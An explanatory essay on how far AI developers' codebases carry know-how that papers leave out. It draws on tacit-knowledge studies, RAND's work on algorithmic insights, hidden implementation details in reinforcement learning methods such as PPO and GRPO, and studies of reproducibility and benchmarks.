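# Codebases and internal tooling as carriers of AI know-how

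## What an AI developer's codebase contains, and what tacit knowledge is

A codebase is all the source code, configuration files and change history that an organisation maintains for a system. At a company that builds large AI models, it includes the model's own code, programs that prepare the training data, software that spreads one training run over thousands of chips, tests, and the service that answers users. These programs contain much of what the company's engineers have learned, including a good deal that never appears in a paper. An employee or an intruder with access can copy all of it. It is harder to judge how useful the copy would be to someone else, because engineers also rely on tacit know-how, meaning skill that they have not written down or cannot fully write down.

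### How developers make a model, and with what software

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their training software private, so the best inventory comes from a laboratory that publishes its software. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the data, code and training logs. The larger Olmo model has 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights), which is small compared with frontier models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model nearer the frontier, with 550 billion parameters, for which the chip maker NVIDIA released training recipes and data. Closed developers presumably have a counterpart for most of the programs below, though outsiders cannot easily check.

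Work begins with data, which engineers prepare using a chain of tools called a data pipeline. The Olmo team assembled a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and drew a training mix of just under 6 trillion from it. In the team's pipeline, a program called datamap-rs processed the documents, duplodocus removed duplicates, and dolma3 held the recipes for mixing sources.

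Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict text, while a training framework (Olmo's is OLMo-core) splits the model and its data over many chips. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on this, mostly on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 processors, including restarts after crashes and two short extra stages, one weighted towards maths, code and question-answering and one on long documents. Cluster orchestration software handles such restarts; it assigns work to chips and recovers when some fail. The framework relies on kernels, small programs that each run one operation fast on a particular kind of chip. NVIDIA used kernels from Transformer Engine, an open-source library, for Nemotron's four-bit arithmetic.

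Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. Engineers have the model imitate worked examples, often train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt. The Olmo team used the codebase Open Instruct. NVIDIA has separate libraries for the training itself, NeMo RL, and for the tasks and graders, NeMo Gym. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another developer's model, cites both. Some developers build a lot of their own infrastructure for this stage. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a Harness Pool that hosts several agent harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), a Payload Porter that buffers tens of thousands of recorded attempts, and a Sample Mixer that keeps training batches to a chosen mix.

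Evaluation happens throughout these stages. An evaluation harness, OLMES in Olmo's case, tests the model and computes its scores, and a companion program, decon, deals with test questions that have slipped into the training data. The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for users. NVIDIA used the serving program TRT-LLM to measure Nemotron's speed and a different one, vLLM, to measure the speed of competing models.

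Developers change the sequence of training stages from one model to the next. For the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA added a trillion tokens of training with a larger model as teacher, and gave one of them an extra stage of software-engineering tasks.

### Knowledge that people have not written down, and knowledge that they cannot

Running these programs takes judgement that the code does not contain. Post-training the first large Olmo reasoning model took about nine days. The team ran each stage several times with different settings, because by their account theory gives too little guidance on which settings will work, and someone had to decide from the results which run to trust.

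The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this kind of skill its name. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins by observing that "there are things that we know but cannot tell"; his better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension*. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still need bedside practice under a teacher to recognise them. Polanyi thought that better instructions would not close this gap completely, because an instruction works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow it, and through that effort she discovers something the teacher could not tell her.

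Harry Collins, a sociologist of science interested in how such knowledge travels between laboratories, gives a more practical definition. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) counts as tacit those things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Collins separates these two cases in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and in a reply to its reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, at least a bit at a time, but has not been because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, which science could in principle explain. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group and sharing its sense of, for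 example, how good is good enough. Collins sees no foreseeable way to write it down.

Collins's first evidence came from the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric"), a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members and those of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and telephone calls to one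 that already had a working laser, or by a transfer of staff.

Secrecy explains part of this. Some scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But often the people with the working laser did not know what made it work. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory could see, only because of his earlier experience, that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which everyone then thought insignificant. People also mistook unimportant details for essential ones. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a recipient found the job impossible. Yet a British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. People twice tried to learn from a middleman who "had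 all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself, and they failed both times.

It is unclear how far this carries over to software. Collins called his case untypical, and probably untypically suited to his thesis, because the field was new and the work experimental. He also came to think that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that people could have written it down. If so, a fuller record might have supplied much of what a visit did, and a codebase is a very full record. The laser study offers only a hint on this. A later article gave scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to build from it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

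### Papers, notes, code and people

| Carrier | What it can hold | What it tends to leave out | How easily others copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The main idea, headline settings, results | Settings that the authors thought obvious or chose to withhold; most failures | Anyone can download a published paper |
| Internal notes (design documents, experiment logs, messages) | Reasons for decisions, experiments that failed | Whatever nobody thought to record | Quickly, for anyone with access |
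| Code | Every step and setting that the computer executes | The reasons; the data, chips and network around it | Exactly and quickly, for anyone with access |
| People | Judgement about faults, priorities and which results to believe | The fine detail of large programs | Nobody can copy a person; a rival has to hire them or get them talking |

Developers who want others to reproduce their work announce the result in a paper and release the code needed to run the recipe. The *Nemotron 3 Ultra* report gives the peak learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) and the schedule for lowering it, but for most other settings it refers readers to the report on an earlier model, and the recipes are in a public code repository. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), about a version of Nemotron trained for olympiad mathematics, likewise directs readers to one repository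 for the reinforcement learning recipe and another for the program that generates the proofs.

Code also records some of what Collins's scientists failed to mention. His 2001 classification includes knowledge that its owner does not recognise, as when an experimenter does something in a certain way without realising that it matters. If an engineer's unnoticed habit is a line in a configuration file, a thief who copies the file gets that line, even though neither of them knows that it is important. Collins also observed that "turnkey" methods, which package a difficult procedure so that others can simply run it, can replace the need for tacit knowledge. A well-made training framework is roughly such a package. The developers of a Hebrew language model, *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), used two existing libraries without having to work out how to write them. They did their supervised fine-tuning in NeMo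 RL, and in a later stage nearly doubled the speed by using Megatron-LM underneath it.

This has limits. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work and they gave up. A program can be copied exactly, but the copy does not include the cluster and data its developers tuned it for. It also lacks the programmers' understanding of it, which the computer scientist Peter Naur thought no text could contain.

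People still have to make some decisions, however good the code is. Towards the end of pretraining Nemotron, NVIDIA's engineers averaged saved copies of the model in many ways and picked the average with a "balanced trade-off" between knowledge, maths and code. Software can produce and score the candidates, but people chose which balance to prefer. A thief who wanted to train the next model would have to make a similar choice without having seen how earlier choices turned out.

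### Stolen weights and stolen insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, tries to define what there is to steal apart from the finished model. It uses the term algorithmic insight for a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. The term covers practical implementations as well as ideas, and the paper sorts insights by whether they apply in pretraining (model designs, ways of cleaning data), in post-training, or in running the finished model. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that public knowledge into its own implementation. By this definition, a codebase holds many algorithmic insights alongside a great deal of ordinary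 software.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe may exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads, and that a thief can go after any of them. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Stealing the codebase adds little when an insight is that small. If code transfers know-how that conversation does not, that know-how should be mostly in large, intricate systems.

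Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research. A stolen insight comes with no model to run, but it may improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. A thief without those resources might still sell the insight to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. A thief who obtained the technique before it was published would have had nothing to deploy, but could have made each of their later language models much more useful. The two assets overlap slightly, since weights also reveal some of the techniques behind them.

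This is a reasoned argument, and I would not read it as a measurement: no thefts of known size stand behind it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their framework, which also grades levels of security, on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 experts. They state that they do not quantify the impact of particular thefts, but they cite an estimate for the whole field. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to roughly tripling compute each year. This estimate covers all algorithmic progress, published and secret, so it does not measure the value of any one company's secrets.

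Their example of better algorithms making up for scarce hardware is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks but cost far less to train. DeepSeek also shows how much the condition about resources matters, because a thief with its methods but no cluster would have been a long way from having its models. The reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

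Collins noticed that the number of visits a laboratory needed to build a working laser depended partly on the expertise it already had. Similarly, a rival developer with its own cluster and experienced engineers may need only the few parts of a stolen codebase that are better than its own. A group with neither might get every file and still be unable to start a training run. The question is whether a copied codebase transfers more know-how than papers or internal notes would, and to which of these recipients.

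## Details that decide results and appear only in code

Reinforcement learning gives unusually direct evidence on whether code holds more know-how than papers do, because researchers have several times compared a published method with the programs that implement it. The earlier studies predate today's language models and mostly used simulated robots. A learning program, the agent, controls the robot by trying movements and collecting a score, the reward, for how well they work. These runs took little computing power, so researchers could train hundreds of agents to see what one small change did.

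### What the PPO paper left out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three programs for TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a method that limits how far each training step can change the agent's behaviour. They were the original code, a version from the research toolkit rllab, and a version from OpenAI's public collection, Baselines. With the same settings and five runs each, they earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 respectively on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the Baselines version scored 2,828, slightly ahead of the original.

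Random seeds explain some of the variation. When the team ran one program ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly. But the gap between 1,939 and 205 is about six times its standard error, so it is hard to attribute to seeds.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) came closer than Henderson and colleagues to isolating the responsible lines of code. It examined PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a simpler successor to TRPO that OpenAI introduced in 2017. The PPO paper's main idea was clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round of updates. Engstrom and colleagues found nine other changes in OpenAI's code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and called them code-level optimisations.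 For example, the code rescaled rewards by a running measure of their spread, started the network from a particular pattern of weights, and on some tasks lowered the learning rate during training.

They then ran both methods with and without these extras, training at least 80 agents for each figure.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
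| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, PPO with its code-level extras beat plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the extras, PPO fell 56 points behind on Walker2d, and its lead shrank to 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. A version with tuned extras but no clipping beat the version with only clipping on all three tasks.

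The Humanoid result for TRPO with extras needs some caution, because the team searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but gave PPO OpenAI's standard set. This does not affect the drop from the first row to the second. Someone who implemented PPO from the paper alone would have got an agent not much better than TRPO's. Copying the code would have given them most of the improvement, but they would not have known where it came from.

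Other researchers then tried to list all the implementation choices that affect results. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) built more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) links each detail to the line of OpenAI's code that contains it. One detail is a small constant in the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. OpenAI's program hard-codes it at 0.00001, a thousand times the default in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. The PPO paper does not mention the constant.

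Not every detail on the list matters. OpenAI's program standardises one quantity within small batches of data instead of across the whole batch, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this made little difference. The code does not mark which lines are essential, so anyone modifying it has to find out by experiment.

It also matters which version somebody copies. Successive versions of OpenAI's own PPO program scored 274.8, 114.3 and 409.3 on the Atari game Breakout, according to figures that the ICLR Blog Track post gathered from different reports, so the test conditions may have varied. Two independent libraries that closely matched the last version scored about 400. A thief who took the middle version would have had OpenAI's code but a poor result. Taking the change history as well would have helped.

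### Rebuilding OpenAI's summariser

The same problem arose when researchers applied PPO to language models. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI system that used human preferences to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and listed more than 20 implementation details. A companion piece, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024), did similar work on OpenAI's 2019 code.

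Some of these details can spoil a run without producing an error message. Programmers pad short training examples to a common length with a filler token, and many use the end-of-text marker as the filler. The training program ignores filler, so it also ignores the real end-of-text markers, and the model never learns to stop writing. Using a separate padding token fixes this. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, interferes with PPO. PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update, and with dropout on, the two probabilities differ even if the model's weights have not changed. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off, as OpenAI had done in earlier work.

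Huang and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's paper, which gave the initial weights of the reward model's output layer as random draws from N(0, 1/(d+1)), where d is the width of the model. The code used a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1), so they called the paper's formula a minor typo. The formula may be correct, because statisticians usually write the variance as the second number, and a variance of 1/(d+1) is the same as a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). Without the code, though, a reader could take 1/(d+1) as the standard deviation, which would make the initial weights about 45 times too small for a model 2,048 units wide.

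### Dividing by length

In early 2025 many groups were trying to reproduce R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek had taught to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek's method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. The model writes a group of G answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer a reward R, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in answer i then receives the same advantage:

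Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a group of four with two right answers and two wrong ones, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get +1 and wrong ones −1. Training lowers the loss

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and rᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps that ratio within ε of 1. At the first update the ratio is exactly 1, so, apart from the shared factor 1/G, each token has a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

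Suppose the two wrong answers are 100 and 1,000 tokens long. Each token in the short one has a weight of −1/100, and each token in the long one has a weight of −1/1,000. The weights add up to −1 for both answers, but training adjusts probabilities token by token, so it pushes against each token of the long answer only a tenth as hard. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers therefore get longer. For right answers the sign is reversed, and training favours the short ones.

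Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this fault and fixed it by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. If the constant is 1,000, every token in both wrong answers has a weight of −0.001. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. Under the old formula, a lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. They named the corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

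They tested both versions on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with competition maths questions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, answers grew less, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. So the fault wasted computing power more than it lowered scores. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this reading, since its performance trends stayed the same with the corrected formula.

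DeepSeek's model wrote longer answers as it trained, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may account for some of the increase. It cannot explain all of the growth, because answers also lengthened while rewards were rising under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

The PPO formula does not divide by response length, but when Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source PPO programs for language models, including trl, OpenRLHF and verl, all five did. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where averaging over length is harmless because every sequence has the same length. The mistake was in the code rather than the paper, so anyone who reused the code reproduced it.

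In the same study, a few lines of prompt template had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given the bare questions, 26.5% with the template recommended for Qwen's maths models, and 0.0% with the template from R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning could undo the damage. A smaller model in the family started at 7.9% with the R1-Zero template and 33.1% with no template, and training brought it to around 40% from either start, given suitable questions. Much of the rise from 7.9% therefore only recovered what the template had lost, and a group that reported all of it as learning would have overstated how much the model learned.

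### From 30 points to 50

*DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates how missing details can decide whether a method works at a useful scale. When the team trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, the model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. Other groups had also fallen short, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details. The team then added its own fixes one at a time, which raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

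| Change, added in this order | Fault it addressed | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Leave cut-off answers out of the loss | Sound reasoning lost marks for hitting the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Answers to a question became nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalise length gradually near the limit | The length penalty was abrupt and noisy | 41 |
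| Average the loss over all tokens together | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | Such questions teach nothing | 50 |

The clipping fault is that the limit holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive stops, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The model therefore becomes more confident in what it already does and rarely takes up anything new. The last repair deals with questions for which all the answers in a group have the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient.

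The team added the repairs in only one order, so the individual steps in the table don't reliably measure the effect of each one. Averaging over all tokens, their answer to the length problem, added one point, though they found that it made training steadier. The overall gap of 20 points is more informative, because the runs at either end used the same starting model and what most people would call the same algorithm, and the settings and rules that made the difference would fit on a page.

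A copy of the code would have supplied all of these details, but it would have helped less with the next model. The team reported that small changes in data or settings could grow into large differences, and that well-founded changes often failed to produce the expected result. They therefore tracked answer length, reward and the randomness of the model's choices throughout a run to judge whether it was going wrong.

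### When two programs disagree about one model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses an inference engine, such as vLLM, to generate answers quickly and a separate training engine, such as Megatron, to calculate weight updates. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in kernels, numerical precision, and the order of additions. Computers round as they go, so changing the order can slightly change the total. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, are affected more, because a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

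The GRPO loss assumes that the model being trained also generated the answers. This is only approximately true when separate engines handle generation and training, because they can assign different probabilities to the same token. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.0 for a few tokens, which means that one engine assigned a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

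*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token was sometimes enough to make training collapse when the sampling engine and the trainer assigned it very different probabilities. The engine might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer as little as 0.01, while their probabilities for the rest of the sequence differed by about 0.001 on average. As these tokens became more common, gradients surged and the model's choices grew increasingly random. Some remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps, but strict filtering, which kept the affected data out of training, prevented it.

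Researchers disagree about how to fix the underlying problem. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes switching from BF16, the format developers commonly train in, to FP16. Both use 16 bits, but FP16 rounds about eight times more finely and covers a narrower range of values. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes the idea that the mismatch is constant numerical noise. In its experiments, the mismatch changed during training, and halving the learning rate at set intervals kept it at a safe level. The September 2026 paper on rethinking the mismatch points out that the simplest correction, which reweights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, ignores that the inference engine also generated the preceding text.

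This dispute hardly matters at first to someone copying a codebase, because the number format, the filter thresholds and the exact versions of both engines come with the files. But the combination may stop working on other chips, where the rounding differs.

### How long outsiders took to find out

Such details would be worth little to a thief if competitors soon found or published them anyway. Several of these became common knowledge. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) described the length fault two months after Liu and colleagues had, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents both Dr. GRPO and DAPO as standard fixes. Some details took much longer than others to receive a good public account.

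| Detail | In use or announced | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's code-level optimisations | July 2017 | September 2019 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 2 years 2 months |
| The full PPO checklist | July 2017 | March 2022 (ICLR Blog Track) | 4 years 8 months |
| Details of OpenAI's summariser | 2020 | March 2024 (Huang and colleagues) | More than 3 years |
| GRPO's division by length | February 2024 | March 2025 (Liu and colleagues) | 13 months |
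| A recipe that matches DeepSeek's score | January 2025 | March 2025 (*DAPO*) | About 2 months |

The first date given for *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) comes from an earlier listing of the paper.

The long delays are weaker evidence of secrecy than they look, because OpenAI had published its PPO code with the paper and its summariser code was also public. The years in those rows measure how long people took to understand programs they could already read and run. Anyone who only wanted the performance could run the code without waiting to understand it. GRPO's length fault was in public methods and programs, so there was no secret to steal, although a company that had noticed it early would have saved some computing power.

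DeepSeek's recipe is the only direct test of the objection, because DeepSeek appears to have withheld details that others wanted. Outsiders took about two months to find methods that worked as well, which suggests that stealing the details would have saved very little time. But those outsiders had help from a large company's engineers, knew what score was achievable, and started from the same open model. A weaker group might have waited for them to publish. It is also unclear whether the outsiders found DeepSeek's own methods or different ones, though that makes little difference to a competitor.

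These cases are also a biased sample, since we know only about those that somebody published. The table leaves out any fault that a company fixed in its own codebase without anyone outside noticing.

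## How much released code helps others reproduce results

Researchers can avoid the bias of published anecdotes by starting from a fixed list of papers and recording every failure. Such studies set two kinds of task. In one, an independent team runs the original code on the original data and checks whether it produces the published results. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, calls this reproducibility, and *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying AI research, uses the same definition. In the other, the team has only the paper and must write the code itself. If teams tried both tasks on the same papers, the difference in success rates would measure how much the released code helps. Few researchers have done this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

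### Rebuilding 255 papers without the authors' code

Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports on 255 papers that he tried to implement between 2012 and 2017, mostly while building a software library. He wrote all the code himself. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he was lenient about large numbers. For example, he would accept a 300-fold speed-up if the paper claimed 700-fold. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The longest effort took four and a half years, on and off.

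Raff then tested 26 features of the papers and found that ten were related to success. The table lists five of those ten, plus code release, which was not related to success.

| What Raff recorded | More often reproduced | Less often reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings he needed to get a near-complete program | One: 45 of 45 | Six or more: 14 of 75 |
| Length of the program | Up to 500 lines: 82 of 103 | Over 1,500 lines: 30 of 64 |
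| Settings (hyperparameters) | Given: 138 of 192 | Not given: 21 of 55 |
| Computing power needed | A consumer graphics card: 24 of 29 | A cluster: 0 of 10 |
| Authors' response to his questions | Replied: 22 of 26 | No reply: 1 of 24 |
| Authors' own code | Released: 92 of 136 | Not released: 70 of 119 |

The number of times Raff read a paper was the strongest predictor, but it is almost a measure of the outcome, because he was already struggling to implement a paper if he had to read it six times. Program length and missing settings are more informative, and they fit the evidence from reinforcement learning, where long programs contained many choices that the papers left out.

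The cluster row is the most relevant to large AI models, though it covers only ten papers. Raff had access to a cluster and still reproduced none of them. He suspected that the papers left out necessary details about how the machines were connected, how jobs were scheduled and how the more complicated software worked, but he lacked the information to check.

Authors' replies seem to have made an enormous difference. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, often to ask about unclear notation, missing steps or missing settings. He reproduced 46% of those papers and 68% of the rest, probably because he wrote mainly when he was stuck. A reply may then have supplied what the paper left out, as a telephone call did for Collins's laser builders. But *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, suggests that authors who knew their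 results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Raff's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the last row, Raff deliberately tried to reproduce papers without looking at any released code, and he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He reproduced 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of the others, a gap that was not statistically significant. This comparison tests whether people who release code also write papers that are easier to implement. People sometimes cite it as evidence that releasing code makes little difference, but it does not measure how much the code would have helped him.

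The overall success rate also calls for some caution, because Raff did all the work himself and a sizeable minority of the papers described well-known methods for which he could consult lecture notes and other material. Someone rebuilding a new and unfamiliar system would have less material to consult.

### Papers with code and papers without

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce AI papers, using the original code where they could find it. They took the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with public code and data (86%), and five of the fifteen with public data only (33%). Counting only full successes widens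 the gap to five of seven against one of fifteen.

This result gives the best single estimate of the value of code, but the evidence is weak. The two groups contain different papers, and researchers who share code may also work more carefully or choose simpler experiments. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time if code made no difference. A paper could also count as a partial success if only one of its many experiments matched. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies the two rates to a decade of AI papers, so its estimate for the whole field depends on the same 22 papers.

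Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that badly documented code is no obstacle as long as the authors share it. I doubt their data can support this. Only papers that share code can have badly documented code, and reproduction succeeded for six of those seven papers, so code problems were bound to look harmless.

Gundersen and colleagues' finding about data is more convincing. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one the paper described, and in four the paper did not explain the split between training and test data. The team failed to reproduce any of these papers. They also failed with both papers whose code was available only as compiled programs, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and they classed these two as papers without code.

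### Whether released code runs at all

Having the code does not guarantee that it will work. Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), in *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, looked for the code behind 402 papers on computer systems and tried to build it into a working program. They obtained and built the code within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the papers. The share rose to 48.3% with extra effort, and to 54.0% when they also counted code that its authors promised would build with reasonable effort. They did not check whether the programs gave the published results, so the project page, the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*, calls the test "weak repeatability".

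These numbers probably make released code look worse than it is. A paper counted as a failure if the team could not obtain its code, which is not a problem for someone who already has a copy. Some of the reported build failures were also wrong. Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”*, a public re-check, lists 34 programs that built even though Collberg's team had reported that they didn't, and only two confirmed failures. But reviewers had not yet checked most of the others and may have started with the results that looked doubtful.

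Reproduction rates in other fields are no better. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collected studies in which researchers had both the code and the data. They failed to reproduce 484 of 1,008 finance studies, 39 of 41 in geoscience, and 1,480 of 2,000 in a survey across several fields. In a 2022 challenge for machine learning papers, participants could not fully reproduce 10 of 28, and in six cases they failed even after talking to the authors.

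Siegel and colleagues say such failures can happen because authors do not record which versions of software libraries they used, other people have different processors or operating systems, old libraries do not work on new hardware, or some results vary from run to run.

A thief who copies a company's codebase would have some of the same problems, though probably not all. Engineers run internal training code every day, so it is less likely to have stopped working than code abandoned after publication. But it only has to work on the company's own machines, so it may not run elsewhere.

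### AI agents with the paper, and AI agents with the code

AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and correct their own mistakes over many steps, make such tests easier to repeat. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference by writing all the code and running the experiments. Agents could search the internet but were not allowed to use the original authors' code or any other replication online. Besides each paper, they received a list of clarifications from its authors.

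Each paper has a marking rubric that one of its authors helped to write. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, covering the code, whether it ran, and whether the results matched. A language model marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average. The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% with an agent harness that stopped it from finishing early.

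OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates as a human baseline. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best attempt counted. On three papers, these experts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. In the first hours o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the experts had overtaken it by the end of the first day.

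Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. The gap between the experts' 41.4% and 100% therefore probably overstates how much the code would have added.

Siegel and colleagues set the opposite task in CORE-Bench. Agents get a paper's code and data and must run the code and answer questions about its output, such as the accuracy of a trained model. The benchmark has 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, each at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent gets a file of instructions but must install the libraries and work out the command itself. The best agent of 2024 solved 21% of the tasks at this level. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded only 26.7% for GPT-5 and 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

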